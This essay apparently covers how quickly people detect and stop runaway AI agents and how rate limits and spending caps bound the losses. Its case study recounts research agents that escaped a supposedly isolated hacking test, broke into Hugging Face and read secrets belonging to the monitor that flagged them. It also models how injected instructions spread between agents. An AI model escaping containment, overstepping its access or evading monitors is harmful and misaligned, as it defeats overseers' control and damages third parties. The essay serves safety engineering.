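Participants in a driving experiment know that something is going to happen, whereas a supervisor may wait months for a failure. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a clock face in regular steps and report its occasional double jumps. Within half an hour they were missing more of them. A supervisor who watches a dashboard for a rare wrong order is doing the same kind of task for an eight-hour shift.

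The retailer can measure this by planting known wrong orders in the stream, blocked from reaching any supplier, and recording which ones the reviewer catches and how many hours she has been working. The catch rate gives a rough detection time. Suppose a tired reviewer has a one-in-ten chance of noticing each wrong order, and the agent places one every five minutes. The first one she notices is, on average, the tenth, which comes 45 minutes after the first. But there is about a 5% chance that she misses all of the first 29 (0.9^29 ≈ 0.05), and the 29th comes 2 hours and 20 minutes after the first.

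Even that is optimistic, because it assumes she judges each order independently. If she let the first order through because 40,000 bottles of detergent seemed plausible before a sale, she will probably let the second through for the same reason.

Companies use alarms so that nobody has to watch a screen constantly, but people then take the absence of an alarm to mean that nothing is wrong. On 14 August 2003, the control room alarms at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, failed shortly after 2:14 p.m., according to the joint American and Canadian investigation. The operators did not find out for more than an hour. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of the company's high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Other grid operators phoned about problems, but FirstEnergy's staff trusted their own screens, which did not show them. The company's computer staff had received automatic pages about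 failing servers but had not checked with the control room whether the alarms still worked. Soon after 4 p.m., the failure spread across the region and cut off power to about 50 million people.

The operators' reaction time that afternoon hardly mattered, because they received no alert. A company therefore also needs to measure how long an alarm can be broken before somebody notices. A lack of alerts can mean either a broken data feed or a quiet night, so the company can have the monitor send a routine signal every minute and set a separate alarm to go off when the signal stops.

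### Approving out of habit

An approval step lets a person catch a bad action before it happens, cutting detection time to zero, but only if the person reads the request. Someone who has approved 500 sensible orders in a row has good reason to expect that the next one will be sensible too, and may develop approval fatigue and start approving orders without reading them.

Time per approval is a better indicator than the approval rate of whether a reviewer is checking orders. A reviewer who approves 99% of orders may be careless, or the agent may be right 99% of the time. But if it takes a minute to compare an order with the stock file and half of all approvals arrive within four seconds, the reviewer is approving at least that half without making the comparison.

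Reviewers often have too much work to properly read every order they approve. Checking 200 orders a day for a minute each takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. If two of the 200 are wrong and the reviewer only has time to read one order in ten properly, she will catch one wrong order every five days on average. The approval log will still show her name next to all 200, which may look like strong oversight to an auditor.

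The experienced Claude Code users in Anthropic's study, who approved less and interrupted more, may have been reacting to approval becoming a formality. Watching for trouble instead could well be an improvement. But an interruption rate doesn't show how quickly people respond, because it counts a programmer who interrupts after three seconds the same as one who interrupts after 30 minutes of wrong edits. To measure response time, a company would have to identify the action that prompted each interruption and measure the time between the two.

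### One person, many agents

A programmer usually has one or two sessions open, but a supervisor overseeing a fleet of agents takes additional time to respond because alerts queue until she can get to them.

Suppose each agent raises one alert an hour, at random, and the person monitoring them needs four minutes on average to deal with each alert, so she can clear 15 an hour. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait before she looks at an alert is a/(c(c − a)) hours, where a is the number of alerts arriving per hour and c is the number she can clear per hour. With ten agents, the wait is 8 minutes. With 14, it is 56 minutes. With 15 or more, the backlog keeps growing until someone helps her or she starts ignoring alerts.

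So four more agents make the wait seven times longer, even though she works at the same speed. The model assumes that handling times vary widely. If every alert took exactly four minutes, the waits would be half as long, but they would still rise sharply as agents were added. The model also assumes that alerts arrive independently, which they don't in a cascade. One wrong order can set off alerts from the purchasing agent, the warehouse agent and the payments system within the same minute, and the alert that explains the others may be last in the queue.

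A company can measure within a week how long the person handling alerts takes to notice a failure and how long she takes to stop it. It should also count the time she spends on false alarms, since they wait in the same queue as real alerts.

### The OpenAI agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face each timed the same failure from their own side. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using the ExploitGym benchmark in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

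These research agents were running without the usual safeguards and were attacking a company rather than trading with one, so they are a poor guide to what a purchasing agent is likely to do. They are more useful for estimating how long people take to notice and stop a failure, because many agents were acting at once across company borders and each company held only part of the evidence.

| Incident (2026, times in UTC) | First wrong action | First alarm | Who noticed | Stop |
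|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Takeover of OpenAI's internal software store** | 26 June, 8:15 p.m. | 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool | 5 July, after the store had broken down |
| **Break-in at Hugging Face** | 11 July, 4:38 a.m. | During the break-in | Hugging Face; OpenAI found its own link on 20 July | Last recovered action 13 July, 2:14 p.m. |
| **Break-in at OpenAI's own systems** | First attempts 9 July; the run that raised the alarm, 19 July | 19 July, 12:03 p.m. | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Staff began stopping the runs 19 July, 5:37 p.m. |

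According to OpenAI's technical report, agents gained administrator rights over an internal software store on 26 June, and a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity the next day. Responders traced the activity to the right test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents carried on for another week, until the store broke down under their traffic late on 4 July. A new alert on 5 July led to a proper investigation, and OpenAI took the store offline the same day.

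Most of the delay here came after detection. People had the alarm and knew which test had caused it, but they misjudged it, perhaps because signs of hacking during a hacking test look like the test working. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response also did not understand that the agents were using the store to exchange messages, or why that mattered. Yet an internal team had seen agents doing this in late May, and had seen that they had internet access they should not have had. If OpenAI counted from those actions, the time to stop would be well over a month. Axios put the earlier warnings in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

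Testing resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents were on the public internet again.

Accounts of the attack that followed give different starting dates because they treat different events as the start. Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted on the blog skybrian-links, dates the recovered actions from 9 July, when the agents were still working from another company's system. OpenAI dates the break-in at Hugging Face to 11–13 July, and the first confirmed leak from one of its servers to 4:38 a.m. on 11 July. Hugging Face's staff could not have detected anything on their own servers before the agents got there, so their response time should be measured from 11 July. OpenAI's should be measured from 8 July at the latest, when its agents reached the internet.

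OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code on a single machine to administrative access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. The attack happened on a Saturday. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to separate real signals from noise, detected the attack while it was under way. But it did not mark the alert as critical, so the on-call team was not paged immediately, and Hugging Face later said it lost valuable time as a result, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since changed its system so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

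The last recovered action came about two and a half days after the first leak. Hugging Face's staff shut down the service that the agents had come in through and cut off their access, but this may not be the only reason the activity stopped when it did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, and could not establish why. When a failure partly stops by itself, the time the damage ended doesn't show how fast people responded, so the log needs a separate entry for when staff used the control.

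OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and the next day OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, while investigating what looked like a separate problem. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, blames inadequate monitoring, which never warned the researchers running the test.

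The separate problem, in the third row of the table, is the only one of the three with a start and an end precise enough to time the reaction. The alarm went off at 12:03 p.m. UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test runs at 5:37 p.m., five hours and 34 minutes later. In San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, the alarm came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning. The published timeline does not show how long it took to wake people, understand the problem and decide what to do, which another company would want to know. The agents kept working throughout. At 2:43 p.m. they were reading the first of 956 stored secrets, some of which belonged to the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm.

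All three of OpenAI's alarms, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, fell on weekends, as did most of the attack on Hugging Face. Four events cannot prove that weekends slow people down, and agents that run all week will cause some incidents on weekends anyway. But a company that has timed its staff only on weekday afternoons doesn't know how quickly its weekend staff would respond.

Responders still had work to do after stopping the runs. At 12:55 a.m. on 20 July, they deleted an administrator account that the agents had created. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down everything using that family of research models, but on 29 July it found another version still running. Some of this work went beyond stopping the original failure, so it would be unfair to count all ten days as response time. But a log that ended at 5:37 p.m. on 19 July would have left out most of the work.

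### Noticing was slower than reacting

On 19 July OpenAI took five and a half hours to act on an alarm. Its agents had already been trying to get into its own systems for ten days, and OpenAI only found out that its agents were involved at Hugging Face nine days after the first leak there. A quicker human reaction or a better stop button would have saved almost no time.

Other AI companies have similar gaps. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also broken into real systems during testing. Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July concerned three organisations, as Anadolu Agency reported, and the misconfigured tests went back to April. Those three months are only an upper limit on the detection time, because a company may know about a breach for a while before it announces it.

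In June OpenAI's tool detected the problem within about a day, and Hugging Face's system detected the attack while it was still going on. In both cases, people either had not yet heard about it or did not think it was serious. A company that recorded only the time of the first alarm would have rated its response well both times. A better measure is the time until someone who could stop the agents knew that they should. Even this measure can miss some of the delay. In the AI Village, people knew early on that the contact list did not exist, but the agents still searched for it for days.

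Once people realise that something is wrong, the volume of activity slows them down. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, which would take one person 49 hours to read at ten seconds each. The company had language models go through the log and says that they did in hours what would usually take days. It lost time at the start because the commercial models it tried first mistook the attack data for a hacking attempt and refused to analyse it, so it had to switch to an openly available model on its own computers. Companies that plan to use AI to understand a failure should test beforehand whether the model will analyse this kind of data.

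The agents' conversation was even larger, with Wijk and colleagues counting more than 70,000 messages and files from roughly 1,200 agents between 8 and 13 July, or over 500 an hour. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They were trying to explain the agents' behaviour in depth, which takes longer than deciding whether to shut them down. But staff in an emergency would face the same trade-off between speed and reliability, because a quick summary from a model might point them towards the wrong agent.

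In two of these cases, an outsider noticed first. Hugging Face knew about the attack days before the company whose agents had carried it out did, and in 2003 neighbouring grid operators knew that something was wrong in Ohio before FirstEnergy did. This makes sense because whoever suffers the damage sees it directly, while the agent's owner sees only an agent that looks busy. A retailer whose agent orders too much may hear about it first from a supplier's warehouse manager. If her email sits in a general inbox until Monday, the weekend counts toward the retailer's detection time. The log should therefore record when anyone first noticed, including people outside the company.

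### From a handful of timings to an estimate

Most companies will have few real failures to learn from, so they will have to rely on false alarms, near misses and tests. Small samples make people overconfident. If 30 responses all took less than ten minutes, the company can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one response in ten takes longer. To lower that limit to one in 100, it would need about 300 timings under similar conditions, all of them less than ten minutes.

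Alerts that nobody answered have to stay in the data, unlike the drivers who never responded. If staff answer 18 of 20 test alerts in four minutes on average and sleep through the other two, the 20 alerts have no meaningful average response time. The useful result is that one alert in ten went unanswered for as long as the test lasted.

Finally, the simplest way to measure how slow the whole response can be is to work out the total time for each incident, rank the totals and compare the worst ones with the time to harm, keeping nights and weekends apart from office hours. Adding up the slowest 5% of times for each stage, such as alerting and understanding, gives the total for an incident in which every stage goes badly. That exaggerates the delay if the stages are unrelated, but they often are related, since someone who takes 20 minutes to wake up at 4 a.m. will probably also take longer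 to make sense of the records.

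## Calculating whether a person can stop a chain in time

To find out whether people can stop a failure in time, a company compares the failure's time to harm with people's time to stop it. If the time to stop is longer, the company has to stop the failure automatically or check the action before it happens.

The company should base its estimate of the time to stop on the slow stops in its records. Suppose half of the retailer's stops take less than ten minutes, but one in 20 takes 40 minutes or more, mostly at night. If the retailer has 20 failures a year that each take 25 minutes to do serious harm, it should expect people to be too late for about one of them, even though the typical stop is fast enough. If staff sleep through more than one alert in 20, the retailer can't rely on people to stop that kind of failure.

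The estimate of the time to harm should also be pessimistic. That time depends mostly on how the loss grows. A loss can come from a single act, build up steadily or multiply. In the examples below, the largest loss the retailer can tolerate, L, is $50,000.

### Harm from a single act

If an agent pays $60,000 to the wrong account and the retailer can't get it back, the time to harm is zero, so a kill switch would come too late. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may fail when agents take consequential actions that nobody can undo.

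The retailer can only require approval beforehand or add a clearance period. A cap on payment size is a form of approval, since it automatically refuses larger payments. The clearance period has to be longer than the slow time to stop, so the retailer would need about an hour. A person or system still has to notice the mistake within that hour, so a payment that looks normal will clear.

Deciding which actions deserve this treatment is harder. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* considers the stakes of an action, whether it is reversible, and what tools and memory the agent has. It lists financial transactions, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. By that standard, nearly everything a purchasing agent does is irreversible, even a $50 order. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a study of AI agents that trade shares,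 suggests irreversible, large or unfamiliar actions as candidates for human approval, but treats the choice as an open problem. For size, at least, L is a natural threshold. Any irreversible action that could lose more than L by itself needs approval or a clearance period. The risk from smaller actions depends on how quickly their losses add up.

### Steady loss

A loss that grows at a constant rate r passes an amount L after a time of L/r. Suppose one purchasing agent places a wrong $50 order every 30 seconds and the retailer can't return any of the goods. The retailer loses $100 a minute, so its loss passes $50,000 after 500 minutes (8 hours and 20 minutes), which gives even the slowest staff time to stop the agent.

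Now suppose 20 agents work from the same faulty stock file. They lose $2,000 a minute and pass the limit after 25 minutes. A typical stop would come in time, but a slow one, at 40 minutes, would not, so the retailer needs an automatic stop for the fleet even though it doesn't need one for a single agent. It could also try to respond faster. Cutting the slow stop to 20 minutes would reduce the loss from $80,000 to $40,000, which is below the limit.

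Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, derives a rule of the same form. The time an AI system can run before people have to intervene equals its safety buffer divided by the speed at which its performance drifts. He tested his theory in simulations and on one partly reconstructed workflow, but not yet in a real business.

His paper also shows how a company can underestimate r. In one example, an agent gets about 67% of its work right and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors. A company that looks only at finished work sees an error rate of 10%, but the rate is 33% on a night when the reviewer is away. The retailer should therefore count wrong orders before anyone corrects them.

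### Multiplying loss

Suppose the purchasing agent misreads each incoming delivery that the carrier's agent confirms as an outgoing shipment, and places two orders to replace the goods. The supplier's agent accepts both orders, the carrier's agent confirms two trucks, and the purchasing agent places four more orders. Each order costs $50 and each round takes 30 seconds.

After step n, the total is 50(1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^n) = 50(2^(n+1) − 1) dollars. After step 4, two minutes in, the retailer has lost only $1,550, which might not worry anyone. After step 8 it has lost $25,550. Step 9 comes four and a half minutes after the first order and brings the total to $51,150, so half of the loss happens in the last 30 seconds.

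For any fan-out m other than one, the total after step n is 50(m^(n+1) − 1)/(m − 1). Each step takes g seconds, so step n comes after n × g seconds. In the table, g is always 30 seconds and only the fan-out changes.

| Fan-out (m) | Step at which the average loss passes $50,000 | Time to harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4.5 minutes |
| 1.5 | 15 | 7.5 minutes |
| 1.2 | 29 | 14.5 minutes |
| 1.1 | 48 | 24 minutes |
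| 1 | 1,000 | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 0.8 | Never; the average total is $250 | No limit |

If the fan-out is exactly one, losses grow at a steady rate on average, as they do with a single agent. If it is below one, each round is smaller than the last on average. With m = 0.8, the first action leads to an average of 0.8 further actions, those lead to 0.64, then 0.512, and so on. The average total, including the first action, is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 actions.

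That figure is an average. If the number of follow-on orders that each order triggers follows a Poisson distribution, about 45% of these failures end with the first order, while a few reach 30 orders or more. The average also rises steeply near the threshold, to ten orders at m = 0.9 and 100 at m = 0.99.

Only actions that can do harm count towards m. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026), which studies agents that launch other agents, multiplies the number of helpers by the chance that each one receives authority to act. If a purchasing agent launches eight helpers to compare suppliers, and each has a one in ten chance of being allowed to place orders, the fan-out is 0.8.

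### Faster people or a lower fan-out?

Halving the response time was enough to keep the steady loss from 20 agents within the retailer's limit, but it does almost nothing against the chain that doubles every 30 seconds. The formula gives a loss of $105 million after ten minutes and about $110 trillion after 20, though the chain would have run out of money or suppliers long before reaching the second figure. To stay within its limit, the retailer would have to cut its slow response from 40 minutes to about four. Each doubling of the tolerable loss, L, allows only 30 more seconds.

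Lowering the fan-out from 2 to 1.5 adds only three minutes, so a small improvement again helps little. The gains are much larger when the fan-out is close to one. Lowering it from 1.1 to 1 extends the time from 24 minutes to more than eight hours, and below one the failure usually ends without any help. The next section covers the limits that can lower the fan-out this far.

The two approaches work best together. At a fan-out of 1.2, the retailer has 14.5 minutes, which is enough for its typical ten-minute response but not for a 20-minute one. Slowing the chain also helps. If each step took five minutes instead of 30 seconds, even a chain with a fan-out of two would take 45 minutes to pass the limit, just longer than the retailer's slow response.

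### The chance that a failure takes hold

The formula gives averages, but a single mistake can die out by chance even when m is above one. This can be modeled as a branching process, in which each action independently sets off a random number of others. Wang and Saxena use one to calculate when a malicious instruction hidden in a message will spread between agents.

In their model, k agents read each message, and each reader follows the instruction and passes it on with probability p. The fan-out is therefore k × p, and the instruction can keep spreading only if this is above one. The chance q that it dies out is the smallest solution between 0 and 1 of

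q = (1 − p + pq)^k.

The spread dies out only if each of the k readers either does not pass the instruction on, with probability 1 − p, or passes it on and starts a branch that later dies out, with probability pq.

Wang and Saxena used the success rates of such attacks in published tests as p. These rates are probably too high for p, since an agent that follows a hidden instruction doesn't always pass it on. The most resistant model in one test, Claude Opus 4.6, followed the instructions 10.7% of the time. With ten readers per message, that gives a fan-out of 1.07 and a 14% chance that one compromised agent starts an outbreak that never dies out. With 20 readers, the chance is 85%. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the instructions 29.6% of the time, so four readers per message are enough to push its fan-out above one.

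The equation applies equally to honest mistakes. With ten readers and a fan-out of 1.07, 86% of failures die out on their own, so the company would have about a one-in-five chance of seeing ten in a row do so (0.86^10 ≈ 0.22). After such a record, it could easily mistake its chain for a safe one.

### Steering takes faster reactions than stopping

A supervisor may prefer to steer the agent rather than stop it completely, adjusting its order limit as the number of wrong orders changes. Delay makes steering much harder, because each correction responds to a situation that has already changed.

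Let x be the number of wrong orders per minute. It grows at a rate a, and the supervisor's corrections reduce it in proportion to what she sees, which is T seconds out of date:

dx/dt = a·x(t) − c·x(t − T),

where c is the strength of her correction. Without a delay, any c greater than a brings the orders down. With a delay, start from c = a, where growth and correction balance, and make the correction slightly stronger. The growth rate of x then changes by −1/(1 − aT) for each unit of extra correction. If aT is below 1, this is negative and the orders fall. If aT is above 1, it is positive, so the stronger correction makes things worse, and no other value of c works either.

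For a process that doubles every 30 seconds, the growth rate a is ln 2/30, or about 0.023 per second. The delay must therefore be less than about 43 seconds, and close to that limit only a narrow range of corrections works. Drivers can react within that time, but OpenAI's staff took hours to act on an alarm.

More sophisticated controllers can do somewhat better. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, proved that a controller with fixed linear rules can't reliably handle delays longer than 2/a, or about 87 seconds here. They did not intend their own design for approaching that limit to be used in practice. In theory, controllers whose rules vary over time can handle longer delays.

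In practice the limit is tighter, because nobody knows exactly how strongly a correction will work. In *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled*, Casella (2020) calculated that governments could steer the epidemic using daily test reports only if the total delay was less than about a quarter of the doubling time, which would be seven seconds for the retailer. Before the lockdowns in the four countries he studied, cases were doubling every four to six days, while the delay was nine to 12 days. He concluded that steering would probably fail once each infected person infected more than about 1.1 others. Halving the delay would raise that threshold only to about 1.2.

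A full stop avoids this problem. It cuts the fan-out to zero, so it works however late it arrives. The delay determines only how much the company has lost by then, but that can still be a lot. In Casella's model of the Italian outbreak, reported active cases peaked at eight times their level when the lockdown began. If a stop takes two minutes to reach everyone in the retailer's chain, four more rounds of orders get through, so it has to start when the loss is only $1,550. An automatic stop can also be too late, so the retailer should compare the stop's full delay with the time to harm, as it does for people.

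### Real chains run out of things to buy

The doubling example requires 1,023 orders in four and a half minutes, and a real chain may well run out of money, stock or trucks first. It therefore makes sense to start with the largest loss that is physically and financially possible. If the agent has access to only $30,000 and can't commit the retailer to more, it can't lose $50,000 however fast it works.

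Natural limits often stop a chain too late, though, because companies keep spare credit and stock to avoid running out. With $5,000 orders, the same chain would pass the limit after 15 orders and 90 seconds, before most shortages had any effect. In the random network of agents that *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) analyses, a failure with a fan-out of two that takes hold reaches about 80% of the agents before it runs out of new ones. Splitting the agents into four isolated groups would limit a failure that starts in one place to about 20% of all the agents.

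Many chains can't multiply, because they have no loop. The retailer's ordinary order leads to a truck booking and two payments, and then the chain ends. The chain in the doubling example could multiply only because the carrier's confirmation led back to new orders.

A failure can die out even when companies' agents form a loop and one company takes several actions for each order it receives. Suppose each retailer order causes three supplier actions, and each supplier action causes 0.2 new retailer orders on average. One trip round the loop turns one order into 0.6 orders, so the failure dies out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) extends this to more complicated networks with a matrix showing how many agents of each type one compromised agent goes on to compromise. The spread is expected to die out if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, its overall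 growth factor per step, is below one. The numbers in the paper's examples are invented, but a group of companies could use their own.

The branching model can also overestimate the time available to stop a chain, because it starts with a single mistake. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, a fake headline led hundreds of agents to sell their holdings within one four-minute decision cycle. With 400 agents, the market crashed in every run, and no agent had to pass the mistake to another. In the retailer's doubling example, a faulty file that starts 100 wrong orders at once would cut the time to harm from four and a half minutes to 90 seconds.

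### Working without a reliable fan-out

The fan-out is also hard to know before a failure. Xing and Lin point out in *Looking Forward* (2025) that some harmful behaviour appears only when many agents run together at full scale, so tests during development can miss it. Reid and colleagues note that the retailer can't see any part of the path that runs through other companies' systems. Companies can't rely on a benchmark instead. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that they have to estimate the rate of spread for each deployment, because capacity, repeated contacts, shared causes and approval rules all change it.

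Even when a company has good data, an average can hide large differences between agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated attacks that spread through agents' shared material. Among agents infected early enough to have time to spread the attack, 43% infected nobody, while the 20% that infected the most others caused 62% of the spread. A retailer that tests a few typical agents could easily miss one that would spread an attack widely, so it should start with the agents that have the most connections. The simulation also found that the time between infections depended mainly on how often agents got a turn. This helps because a company can check its own agents' schedules much more easily than it can predict their mistakes.

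Instead of estimating the fan-out m, the retailer can calculate how high m would have to be for its staff to be too slow. With 30-second steps and a 40-minute response, that threshold is about 1.05. A 20-minute response would raise it only to about 1.13. If five agents read each order, a fan-out of 1.05 means that each one repeats the mistake 21% of the time. The retailer can judge whether 21% is plausible without knowing the exact rate.

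*A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (Russo, 2026) presents a similar calculation for programming agents. Russo examined 33,105 changes that agents had proposed to 2,731 software projects, and linked changes that were open at the same time and touched the same file. He couldn't observe how often a fault crossed such a link, so he calculated how often it would have to cross to keep spreading. In 13 projects, which contained 42.5% of the changes, it would have to cross less than one time in 20. The study doesn't show that faults were spreading in those projects, only that a low rate of copying would be enough. A company could use the same method to decide which chains to protect first.

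If people would be too slow at some plausible values of m, I would treat an automatic stop as necessary.

 The same goes for a chain whose fan-out nobody can estimate at all.

### Slow failures still need people

Some failures leave people plenty of time to respond but are hard for an automatic rule to detect. A purchasing agent might gradually favour one supplier because that supplier's sales agent is persuasive, or accept slightly worse terms every month. If this costs the retailer $500 a week, the loss takes almost two years to reach $50,000. No single order looks wrong, and a threshold tight enough to catch the change would also halt the agent whenever it had a good reason to switch suppliers.

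The time people have to respond varies by industry. Wang and Saxena judge that harm arrives fast in share trading and cryptocurrency, at a medium speed in payments and commerce, and slowly in law. But slow work can still include irreversible acts. A legal agent may take days over a case and then send a confidential document to the other side in a second. That step needs approval, even though people have time to supervise the rest.

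To check the retailer's drifting purchases, someone has to compare several months of orders with prices and sales, ask the supplier about the terms, and decide whether the change makes sense. She can do this during normal working hours, and it hardly matters whether she responds in 40 minutes or a week.

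## Setting rate limits and spending caps

A rate limit slows correct and mistaken orders alike. It gives people time to respond, because a failure that would have multiplied now costs a steady amount per minute until somebody stops it. The retailer also needs a spending cap, which limits the total amount spent.

### The token bucket

Many rate limiters use an algorithm called the token bucket. Its tokens are permissions to act, and have nothing to do with the tokens of text that AI companies charge for. Suppose the purchasing agent's bucket holds up to 20 permissions and gains a new one every ten seconds. Each order uses one. Fairvisor's *Token Bucket*, the documentation for a rate-limiting product, describes what the software does when a request arrives:

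1. It works out how many permissions have built up since the last request and adds them, discarding any above the maximum of 20.
2. If the bucket holds enough permissions, it removes one and passes the order on.
3. If the bucket is empty, it refuses the order.

In any period of length T, the agent can take at most b + pT actions, where b is the number of permissions already in the bucket and p is the refill rate. If b is 20, p is 6 per minute, and people need 15 minutes to stop the agent, it can place at most 20 + 6 × 15 = 110 orders. At $50 each, those orders would cost $5,500.

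The capacity sets the largest burst, and the refill rate sets the long-run pace. Some simpler limiters count orders in fixed windows and reset to zero at the start of each window. freeCodeCamp, a programming education site, points out that this can let through double the intended number around the boundary between windows. Under a limit of 90 orders per 15 minutes, for example, an agent could place 90 just before nine o'clock and another 90 just after.

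The bucket greatly slows the losses from the chain that doubles every 30 seconds. The first four rounds, of one, two, four and eight orders, go through as before. In the fifth round the agent tries to place 16 orders but has only 14 permissions left. After that it gets three new permissions per round, however many orders it attempts. After four and a half minutes the retailer has lost $2,200 instead of $51,150, and from then on it loses $300 a minute. The loss would take at least two hours and 43 minutes to reach $50,000.

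That is enough for the retailer's slow response of 40 minutes, but not for a night when nobody is watching.

| Time until someone stops the agent | Most orders let through | Most it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 110 | $5,500 |
| 40 minutes | 260 | $13,000 |
| 8 hours | 2,900 | $145,000 |
| Friday 6 p.m. to Monday 8 a.m. | 22,340 | $1,117,000 |

The retailer sizes the bucket so that (b + pT) × c stays below L, where b is the bucket's capacity, p is its refill rate, T is the slow time to stop, c is the cost of an order, and L is the loss the retailer can tolerate. With T at 40 minutes and a capacity of 20, the refill rate could go up to about 24 orders a minute before the loss passed $50,000. The capacity also has to be at least enough for an ordinary burst, such as the Monday morning restock, and the refill rate has to be at least enough for the busiest ordinary hour. If normal work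 needs more than the formula allows, the retailer can have a person release the big restocks separately, or it has to respond faster.

The formula should use the cost of the largest possible order, not the average one. If the agent can place $5,000 orders, the same 110 permissions allow it to spend $550,000. One solution is to make each permission worth one dollar. Fairvisor's rule lets each request use a different number of permissions, so a $50 order could use 50 from a bucket that holds 1,000 and gains five a second. An order above $1,000 would never go through, because it would need more permissions than the bucket can hold.

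Some limiters queue excess orders instead of rejecting them. Queuing suits ordinary traffic, but after a failure the wrong orders would keep going out until someone cleared the queue.

### Limits on steps, fan-out and retries

Three orders trigger attempts at six more, but the bucket lets only three of those through, which brings the fan-out down to one. The failure will die out by itself only if the fan-out falls below one, and that takes a different kind of limit.

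The retailer's simplest option is a separate limit for each product. If the agent can order detergent only once a day, the doubling chain ends after the first order, because every follow-on order is for the same detergent. A per-product limit doesn't help if a faulty stock file makes the agent order a thousand different products once each.

A limit on steps works for any product. Each request carries a counter, every agent reduces it by one before passing the request on, and the agent that receives a zero takes no further action. A limit of five steps after the first order would stop the doubling chain at 63 orders, or $3,150. But if each order set off ten more, the same limit would allow 111,111 orders, so the retailer also needs to limit how many actions one action can set off. With a maximum of three, five steps allow at most 364 orders, or $18,200. The counter works only if every agent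 passes it on. If the carrier's agent sends its confirmation as a new message without the counter, the count starts again.

The retailer can also limit the number of orders in progress at once. If the agent may have five open orders and each takes 30 seconds, it can place ten a minute. This is a poor substitute for a rate limit, since the pace depends on how fast the supplier responds. If the supplier's agent starts answering in three seconds, the same limit allows 100 orders a minute. The main advantage is that when someone stops the agent, at most five orders are still open.

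Retries need their own limit. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 110 public reports about agent budgets from 21 software projects, including 63 confirmed cases of overspending. The largest group, with 27 reports, involved retry loops. The collection can't show how common such loops are, because Khan searched for projects with budget problems and a second reader often sorted the reports differently. Still, the fault appeared in 12 independent frameworks, so it isn't limited to one team's code.

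Brooker's advice to wait longer between attempts helps here too. An agent that retries every 10 seconds makes about 360 attempts in an hour. If it doubles the wait each time, from 10 seconds to 20, then 40, it makes nine. Adding a small random amount to each wait keeps agents that failed together from all retrying at the same time. Once an agent has used up its retries, it should report the failure to a person.

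### Three kinds of spending cap

A spending cap can apply to one transaction, a period of time or a whole chain. A cap per transaction stops a single order for $40,000 but not 800 orders for $50 each. A cap per period limits both, but it resets every day or month. If the retailer sets a daily cap of $10,000 and a fault begins on Friday evening, the agent can spend $10,000 on Friday, Saturday, Sunday and again early on Monday before staff return. The maximum loss is then $40,000, compared with the $1.1 million that the bucket alone would allow.

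A cap per chain covers everything that follows from one original request, and it never resets. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) cites a case from late 2025 in which two research agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill. A cap of $500 a day would have cut the bill to about $5,500. A cap of $500 on the whole chain would have stopped the agents within three hours at the average rate of spending. To apply such a cap, the software must identify which actions belong to the same chain. The retailer can mark every order with the number of the original request, but this works only if each agent copies the number correctly.

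The spending cap has to be enforced outside the agent, because agents can't be relied on to notice when they should stop. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading agents to keep estimating how much more of their budget they would need, and to warn the user when they were unlikely to finish. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept spending on tasks that were likely to fail. More capable agents were only slightly better at this (a correlation of about 0.35).

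### Reserving money before acting

Many tools add up spending after each action, so they detect that an agent has passed its cap only after it has overspent. Khan ran a retry loop with a two-cent cap through five common set-ups. Three counted steps and two counted money after each call, and all five overspent in all 30 runs. In a related test with a smaller cap, the overshoot from counting steps reached 1,395% of the cap, because steps have no fixed cost. Khan's own tool, which reserved the estimated cost before each call, never overspent. A four-line counter that used the same estimates also never overspent, so the benefit comes from reserving money rather than from that particular tool.

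Reserving matters more when several agents share a budget. Suppose the retailer has $100 left for the day and three agents each want to place a $50 order. If all three check the balance before any of them orders, each sees $100 and together they spend $150. Khan reproduced this with three agents that checked a shared budget of 60 units before making calls that cost 23 units each. They overspent in all 30 trials. When the software let only one agent at a time check the balance and set money aside, they never overspent. The trials were nearly identical, so they show that the fault can occur but not how often it would occur in practice.

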